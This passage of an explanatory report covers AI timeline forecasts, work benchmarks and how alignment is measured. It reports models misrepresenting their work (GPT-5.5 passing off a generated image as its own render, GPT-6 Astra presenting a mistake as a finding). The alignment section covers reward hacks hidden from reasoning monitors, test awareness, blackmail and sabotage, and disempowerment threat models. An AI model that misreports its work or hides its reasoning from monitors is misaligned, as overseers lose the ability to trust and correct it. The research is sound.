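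Scores have since risen fast. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

The rise reflects bigger budgets and better tools as well as better models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Customers can buy such tools too, so the later scores fairly measure what AI can do, but the trend is steeper than it would be from better models alone.

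The budget also helps explain why a rising score need not change a market at once. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, well above the average human price. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result. The client still has to find out which results are acceptable, and AI is bad at that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge overrated the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by factors of 2.9 and 2.3. In one case, GPT-5.5 passed off a picture from an image generator as a render of its own crude 3D model of a bathroom. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software.

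These projects also show a limit of METR's time horizon, which depends on work being harder for AI when it takes people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as human time rises. In minutes, models finish some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled professional can write down quickly. A 27-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean that AI can do 27-hour projects in architecture.

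A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, where AI would probably do worse. They also left out back-end programming, where AI would probably do better, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their platform.

### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Employees usually have to work out more for themselves than freelancers, whose projects come with a complete brief. Epoch AI has tested AI on that kind of work by giving it some of Epoch's own. The trial grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, in which one researcher tried to hand over his tasks in February 2026 and the AI failed all of them. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October, Epoch had given six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research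 articles.

Epoch graded the results against the standards it applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task to AI. The top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier requirements. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models, and a researcher who missed the mistake would have published a false result.

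*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models in the November round met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so it is risky to let them approve their own output.

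The result "none on any task" makes AI's abilities look more static than they are. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones AI can't do. The trial is also small and covers only one organisation, whose staff wrote the standard.

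Other tests of office work show the same gap between partial and complete success:

- The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes multi-week projects built from thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. Fable 5 had the best average but met every requirement on only 3% of them.
- In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of 50 professional tax assignments, the best model passed 10.8% of attempts.
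- In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which uses professional tasks with checkable outcomes, the best model had an average score of 77% but passed only 46% of the tasks.

Arithmetic explains some of the gap. Suppose a job has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others. It gets the whole job right with probability 0.9^20, or about 12%. Improving by eight percentage points on each requirement, to 98%, raises that probability to about 67%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows why a model can meet most of a job's requirements and still automate very little work, and why that could change quickly.

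### What firms and employees do with AI

AI is widely used at work, but not intensively. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees said they use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% said they use it daily. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) has the strongest evidence for the sceptics. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37% while the best scores on the Remote Labor Index rose several-fold.

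Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But revenue may not be keeping up. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks the head of the Alignment Research Center why revenue growth is slowing if AI progress has doubled. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that demand for freelancers is shifting between kinds of work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours.

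These figures are strong evidence against the view that the economy will change as fast as the benchmarks do, but weak evidence about what AI can do, because a firm may hold back over legal risk, old software or staff who haven't learned to use the tools. Profit is a particularly poor gauge because, if AI cuts costs for every firm in a market, competition can force them to pass the whole saving to customers, leaving profits unchanged. Surveys also lag, since a firm that answered in mid-2026 was describing projects it had planned around older models.

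Averages can also hide where AI matters most. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors that can make good use of the strongest models, such as chip design and finance, rather than from the economy as a whole. Even there, the best model scores just 12% on their test of such work.

### Why the argument doesn't wait for the economy

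AI research skips most of the slow stages. At an AI company, the people who invent a model also build the product and are its first users. They don't need approval from a hospital or another firm's purchasing department, so new models can help them almost at once. Stewart reports that OpenAI's internal spending on coding agents is rising sharply. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to speed up a training script as much as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight hours.

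This convincingly answers the argument from diffusion, but not the hardest-task argument, which applies equally inside an AI company. Speeding up a script is a well-specified task, whereas Epoch's models did badly at planning research and recognising what mattered in the results. METR's results on judgment tasks point the same way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the need to learn from the real world limits invention is also in dispute. Christiano argues in the interview with Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling it. If so, the first premise of the short-timelines argument could come true while most firms were still running pilot projects.

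Mathematical results from 2026 refute the older sceptical claim that AI can only rearrange what people have already worked out. In October OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. As of mid-November, OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof.

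Anthropic and OpenAI followed on 23 November with AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (*VP ≠ VNP*, November 2026) called the result "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". On 24 November OpenAI proved that the number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n matrices grows as n^2.25, where many researchers had expected n^2. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics, was also found with AI that month.

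This is first-rate original work, but it comes from fields where a computer can check the answer, and people had already posed the questions, often decades earlier. Much of a manager's or a doctor's work has no equivalent of Lean to check it. AI research lies somewhere in between. A researcher can check whether a new algorithm lowers a model's loss, but each check may take an expensive training run, and nobody supplies a list of the right algorithms to try. The results in mathematics are therefore better evidence that AI could take over AI research than that it could soon run a hospital.

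### What would favour each side in 2027

The Remote Labor Index gives the clearest forecast to check. The best score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in just over a year, so the odds of success rose about 27-fold, from about 1:39 to 0.7:1, doubling about every two and a half months. At that rate the best score would reach 80% by about June 2027 and 95% by the end of that year. Some slowdown is likely even if AI keeps improving, since the gains from better tools and bigger budgets were partly one-off. A second human professional wouldn't match the first on every project, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%.

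| Evidence by December 2027 | Favours short timelines | Favours the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | The best score passes 80% | The best score stalls at 50–60% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | A model meets the standard for planning research | Scores pass 90%, but staff still redo the open-ended work |
| Mathematics and computer science | Specialists take up questions and theories that AI proposed | AI keeps solving hard problems, but people choose nearly all of them |
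| AI companies | Researchers let AI choose most experiments, and progress speeds up | Researchers still choose, and progress stays near its present pace |

The second and fourth rows matter most because they test whether AI can do the part of research that now limits the rest. A forecaster would learn little from another flat year in McKinsey's profit figures, since both sides expect most firms to change slowly. A sharp rise would be more informative and would count against Narayanan and Kapoor.

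## Turning the evidence into probabilities for dates

A forecast of dangerous AI gives a probability for each date. To produce one, the forecaster must decide which milestone to forecast, which methods to use, how much weight to give each method, how much to widen the range of dates in case all the methods are wrong, and whether to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Two people with the same evidence can disagree about any of these decisions.

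Skipping the first decision does the most harm. The *State of AI Report 2026*, a yearly review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its nine predictions for the next twelve months with "AGI 2027". Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that Benaich doesn't define AGI, so nobody will know how to grade the prediction. Benaich does grade old predictions, and counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong.

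### A forecast built step by step

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update is a good example to follow because it shows each decision behind its forecast. Lifland and colleagues used three methods to forecast when an automated coder will arrive. These extrapolate trends in METR's time horizon, AI companies' revenue, and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They prefer the third method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, while the uplift it would give is easier to guess.

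The simplest version of the uplift method needs three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were that AI already made coding 2 times as fast, that the amount by which this speedup factor exceeds 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make coding 20 times as fast. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At five months per doubling, that is about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

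| Change to one input | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| The excess doubles every 3.6 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest | November 2027 |
| AI now makes coding only 1.2 times as fast | May 2029 |
| An automated coder has to make coding 32 times as fast | September 2028 |

The last input is the vaguest, but changing it moves the date by only four months, because a quantity growing exponentially goes from 20 to 32 quickly. Errors about the present affect the date more.

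Each forecaster then weighted the three methods and adjusted the result. The methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is only weak evidence, because better coding agents would raise time horizons, uplift and revenue together, and a break in the trends would probably make all three methods inaccurate.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
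|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts are about two years apart in the middle column, which is the one newspapers quote, but 40 years apart in the last column. The forecasters mostly agree on how soon an automated coder could come, and disagree on how long it could take if something disrupts the trend. Lifland's late date of 2070 reflects a range widened to allow for model error, because no extrapolation of a fast exponential would produce that date by itself.

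All these dates assume that companies develop AI as fast as is technically feasible. A legislator who thinks a slowdown is possible has to adjust the probabilities to account for it. For example, if the chance of a milestone by some date is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%.

### From *AI 2027* to the summer of 2026

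*AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues that made the group famous, came out in April 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, AI in the scenario completely automates coding in early 2027, and the intelligence explosion follows late that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described this as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. FutureSearch, which contributed forecasts to the scenario, also put less probability on early dates than the main team did.

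The group's next model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), predicted full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

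In April the forecasts returned to mid-2028 and mid-2030. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that they cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months because METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had kept to it. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change rests on his judgment of what the milestone requires, which METR's graph can't confirm.

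The group also checks its scenario against events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the takeoff that *AI 2027* placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or later if growth in computation and staff slowed. With more data, the estimated pace rose to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August.

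### The forecasts of 10 November 2026

Within three months, METR's assessment of Anthropic suggested that AI was speeding up progress more than the August forecasts had expected. The group estimated from it that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. On this one measure, progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The estimate also contradicted the assumption that had pushed the forecast dates later a year earlier.

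Lifland and colleagues responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | What it assumes | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments keeps improving at the recent rate, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
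| Automation levels | Anthropic's share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps shifting as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the Epoch index adds more uplift than the last, and this bonus keeps growing in a straight line | December 2027, or July 2027 if there was no meaningful automation a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better algorithms alone can keep the loop going, which leads to superintelligence in about a year | Some time in 2027 |
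| AI Futures Model, filtered | The August model is right, but only its runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration by now count | February 2027 |

After weighing the evidence, all the forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody slows development substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts before 2028. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher only by the end of 2028.

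The February date deserves the least trust. It comes from runs to which the model had assigned a very low probability, and nobody has tested how the model behaves in that range. In a typical one of these runs, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's evaluation-design task, where models produced nothing METR would call useful. When the forecasters also required the acceleration in May to have been only 1.2-fold, the dates moved later.

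Davidson's model assumes the self-sustaining loop, so it shows how fast the loop could run but not whether it exists. The labour-uplift date is the latest of the six, even though it rests on staff polls that probably overstate the uplift. However, the forecasters think the uplift may grow faster than exponentially. They also published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

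How far one surprising report should move a forecast depends partly on how likely the report is to be wrong. Suppose a reader gave 90% to something like the August model, in which a 1.7-fold acceleration by November had a 4% chance, and 10% to a faster model, in which it had a 40% chance. If METR's figure is correct, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the faster model from 10% to 53%. But if METR had a 15% chance of arriving at such a figure even when the real acceleration was smaller, it rises only to 23%. METR's own range was wide, so such an error is entirely possible, and most of the argument over the November update depends on how likely it is.

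### What other forecasters expect

Paul Christiano, who has led alignment work at OpenAI and headed the US government's AI Safety Institute, told Patel in November that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. His forecast is at least as bold as the AI Futures Project's. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

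The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects slightly later dates. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but also thinks many of the November revisions merely corrected for not having paid attention to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying.

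Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047.

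The expert median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, a condition people usually omit when they quote it. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't moves the median to about 2057 and puts the chance of AGI by 2039 at roughly 20%. The definition's cost limit and majority-vote requirement also make the date later, and a superhuman AI researcher kept inside one company would not count. But definitions can hardly explain a gap of more than twenty years, because anyone who expects such a researcher in 2027 expects it to build broader systems soon afterwards, and the median expert evidently doesn't expect broader systems that early.

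The panel also answered before METR's assessment, so its next round will be more informative than this one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of respondents to a newer survey of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. That is evidence about how worried researchers are, and a person can be worried without expecting AGI soon.

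Some well-known sceptics have argued for longer timelines on technical grounds. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that advanced AI is several decades away. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, holds that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack a model of the world and the ability to plan. In 2024 LeCun expected human-level AI to take "several years if not a decade", with a long tail beyond that, so newspapers that group him with people who expect decades exaggerate the disagreement. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, describe the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as more sceptical still, because he doubts that deep learning can reach human-level AI at all.

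Their review, for the research organisation RAND, adds that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

### Who has been right so far

The field's early forecasting record is bad. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 he expected machines to be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Two years later Marvin Minsky thought the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. Both were reasoning from a handful of programs that did clever things on small, simplified problems. Today's forecasters have trends measured over several years, which is a real improvement, but they still have to guess, as Simon and Minsky wrongly did in the 1960s, what level of progress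 would be enough for advanced AI.

Studies of old predictions suggest that forecasters tend to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked, though Sarma and colleagues caution that the dataset is small. In recent forecasts, the expected wait has shrunk. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus, which uses an easier definition of AGI than most, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the wait fell from fifty years to seven. In the large survey of AI academics, the median for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.

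Over the last two years, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* has the most useful scorecard, since 421 people had written down numbers in advance.

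| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

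Respondents predicted benchmark scores well, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and too high for public concern. Those who expected machines to outdo people at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. People can agree on benchmark forecasts and still disagree about when AGI will arrive. Erdil and Lifland, for instance, differ mainly over how much can be inferred from benchmarks about the distance to AGI, so another year of accurate benchmark forecasts would not resolve their dispute.

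Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared how well different groups predicted AI progress over the 18 months to October. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it. Those who overestimated it were mostly company leaders, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to eighteen.

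Predictions about AI's effects on society have erred the other way, by being too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as misses, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most publicized predictions, which are not a fair sample. Still, a forecaster who corrects for both kinds of error would move dates for new abilities somewhat earlier and keep dates for mass unemployment the same or move them later.

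Repeatedly missing in the same direction is a worse sign for a forecaster than missing once, and anyone who can tell which way their next revision will go should make it now. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes an update made after two models beat expectations and their successors beat the revised expectations too. But forecasters can also overcorrect, as Ajeya Cotra's forecasts show. In February, Cotra guessed in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the time horizon on software tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. METR's highest figure in November was 27 hours.

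### Reasons to discount a forecast

Company leaders have an interest in short timelines, which help them raise money and hire. Sarma and colleagues point out a circularity. The firms that invest most also make the most aggressive predictions, and the investment then looks like evidence for the predictions. A firm may also spend heavily because it doesn't want a rival to get there first. Todd's rule is a reasonable way to discount company leaders' forecasts, and it is better than ignoring them, since these leaders see models that nobody else does. Sceptics have interests as well. LeCun, for example, has long promoted a rival design. Safety organisations also have an interest in short timelines, because their work looks more urgent if AI is close.

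Forecasts that share sources should be discounted more than most readers discount them. METR's assessment, the filtered model and most of the November extrapolations rely on Anthropic's data. In the spring, Redwood Research called one Anthropic staff survey "approximately the only direct public evidence" of how much AI was speeding up research. Suppose a reader starts at 20% and hears from four forecasters, each of whose opinions would double the odds if it were independent. Four doublings turn odds of 1:4 into 4:1, or 80%. But if all four based their opinions on the same report, the odds should double only once, to 1:2, or 33%. Even the RAND review is less independent of the debate than it seems, because language models drafted most of its text, though its researchers checked the claims and citations.

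A group's median forecast also depends heavily on who is in the group. The 421 people in the survey that Epoch AI analysed came mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and people who dismiss the subject seldom subscribe to such a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines that beat people at everything by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, the median respondent's best guess for AGI was 2032, about 18 years earlier than the expert panel's.

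### A mixture of three scenarios

One way to combine this evidence is to describe a few possible futures, give each a probability, and estimate the chance of the milestone in each. The numbers below are invented. The milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, and the assumption is that nobody deliberately slows development.

In the first scenario, AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds it up further, and this continues for several years. In the second, progress continues at about the recent rate, but AI improves more slowly at research judgment and messy work than at coding. In the third, money, chips or ideas run short, or present methods never produce AI that can do the last few tasks.

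| Scenario | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 30% | 60% | 90% | 98% |
| Steady trend | 45% | 4% | 35% | 85% |
| Stall | 25% | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| **Mixture** | | **20%** | **44%** | **75%** |

The 2028 figure is 0.30 × 60% + 0.45 × 4% + 0.25 × 1%, or 20%. The acceleration scenario contributes nine-tenths of that. Readers with other views can keep the scenarios and change the weights.

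| Weights (acceleration / steady / stall) | By end of 2028 | By end of 2031 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 37% | 65% | 87% |
| 30 / 45 / 25 | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| 5 / 35 / 60 | 5% | 20% | 53% |

Which weight matters most depends on the date. Moving ten points from the steady trend to acceleration adds 5.6 points to the 2028 figure and 5.5 to the 2031 figure, but only 1.3 to the 2040 figure. Moving the same ten points to the stall instead lowers the 2028 figure by only 0.3 points, the 2031 figure by 3 and the 2040 figure by 5.5. So for a 2028 estimate, by far the most important question is whether the research loop will keep accelerating, and arguments about the 2030s matter little. For 2040, the weight on a stall matters most.

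The probabilities within each scenario are also guesses. Cutting the acceleration scenario's figure for 2028 from 60% to 40% lowers the total by 6 points, slightly more than moving ten points of weight does. The 2031 figure is harder to bring down. To get it down to 10% with these scenarios, a sceptic would have to give the stall a weight of about 83% and acceleration no weight.

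## Judging whether alignment is keeping pace

Forecasters can plot AI ability on METR's time horizon or the Epoch index, but alignment has no agreed scale, so nobody can compare the two trends to see whether alignment is falling behind. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", although researchers have built benchmarks for common failures such as deception and flattery.

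A benchmark covers only the failures somebody has thought of. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, a skill that could help a model keep a plan out of the text that monitors read. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark for that skill did not exist yet.

### What can stand in for a yardstick

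The most direct substitute is the rate of misbehaviour in tests. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes the company's preferred version in *Alignment is not solved*. One AI, the auditor, gets a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant for the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A third model then judges the transcript. Leike calls this very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

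A model may behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice tests, and removed it. The final version noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. That is reassuring, because if the model had behaved well only when it noticed a test, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike's best guess is that awareness of tests has a small effect compared with the progress Anthropic measured, though he can't vouch for other companies' models.

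Training on the tests is harder to rule out. After blackmail and similar sabotage by AI agents became well known, Anthropic made training data specifically to prevent it, and the measured rate has been essentially zero since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Either the tendency is gone or the models have learned to recognize that kind of scenario, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

Tests also miss rare failures. If a model sabotages its work once in 100,000 runs, an audit of 10,000 runs has about a 90% chance of finding nothing. A company that runs a million agents a day would still average ten cases of sabotage a day.

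Researchers can also look for evidence inside the model, or train it to report on itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "introspection adapters", which train a model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning. The technique also works on models fine-tuned in very different ways. But a list of the behaviours found doesn't show how many remain undetected. A model's report is also much harder to check when the behaviour arose on its own than when researchers planted it.

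A different kind of measure asks how well a weaker supervisor can guide a stronger system, since people will eventually have to supervise work they could not do. Researchers imitate this with a weak model as teacher and a stronger one as student:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, and the student scores 75% when trained on the teacher's answers and 80% when trained on correct ones, the student has recovered 75% of the gap. This measure comes closest to the hard part of alignment, but calculating it requires the right answers, which nobody will have for superhuman work. A small model's mistakes may also be very different from a human supervisor's.

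### Training rewards what graders can see

Google's October 2026 account of a training run gives a real example of the Lance Armstrong problem, in which training rewards a model for hiding bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for "reward hacks" (ways of earning the reward without doing the task properly) accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

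| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related words | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose there were 100 hacks in some period at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned. If hacks rose in line with the features that suggest them, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have quadrupled, while anyone monitoring the model by counting suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

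In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacking about as often, so the penalty probably caused the change. The experiment was small and not part of training any production model. It also doesn't show that the model decided to deceive anyone, since training would favour silent hacks over discussed ones whether or not the model had that aim. At the end of the run with the penalty, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks.

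Google presents the run as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. This is a good partial reply, because developers who know about the mistake can avoid it. But if they use a warning sign in training, they can no longer fully trust it, so they have to leave some useful signals out of training, even when using them would quickly improve a score.

According to Patel's summary of the November interview, Paul Christiano thinks that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will also help for the next few generations of models. After that, the graders may face work they can't judge.

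### Evidence from weak systems may not carry over

Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, splits the worst version of the alignment problem into two claims. The first is that AI agents may become powerful enough to disempower humanity, and the second is that they may be motivated to do so once they have the option. Carlsmith asks sceptics of the first claim to suppose it were true and consider the second separately. Today's tests can't settle the second claim because present models don't have that option (the King Lear problem).

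Leike accepts a version of this worry. He writes that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can understand what their models produce. They rely on this when they write training data and read transcripts. If people couldn't follow a model's actions, the work would be more like raising a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

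Even with current AI, evidence about alignment in one use may not apply to another. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents working towards a common goal produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did. A company that tested only single agents would have missed this.

A failure to carry over is so serious because the first bad one might be irreversible. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, thinks this is unlikely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes him as saying "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that no new model will get a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital, improve slowly during training, and have so far arrived in smooth steps. He thinks developers can therefore find each model's faults and correct them in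 the next.

That is how developers handled the failures of 2025, and it should keep working while each model is only a little stronger than the people and models checking it. It would work much less well if AI research became several times faster. MIRI notes that within a year, Go AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Progress in research is unlikely to be that fast, but even at half the speed, developers would have only a couple of years to learn from failures they could understand.

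The optimists' other argument is that language models start out much closer to human values than older AI systems did. In 2019 prominent researchers were still debating whether AI could ever learn such values, because systems such as AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against themselves. Transformer quotes Garriga-Alonso's view that language models understand human values "fairly innately" because they are pretrained on human writing. A model could understand these values without caring about them, but a developer can at least tell it in plain words what to aim for.

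A reader's comment on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* goes further, arguing that pessimists before 2020 expected artificial intelligence to look like ruthless optimisation, but it turned out to look like "multitudes of humans". The commenter accepts that training agents on long tasks will make them more single-minded, but argues that this won't be enough to overcome their good starting point and the added safeguards, including monitoring of their written reasoning. The Google run somewhat weakens monitoring as a safeguard.

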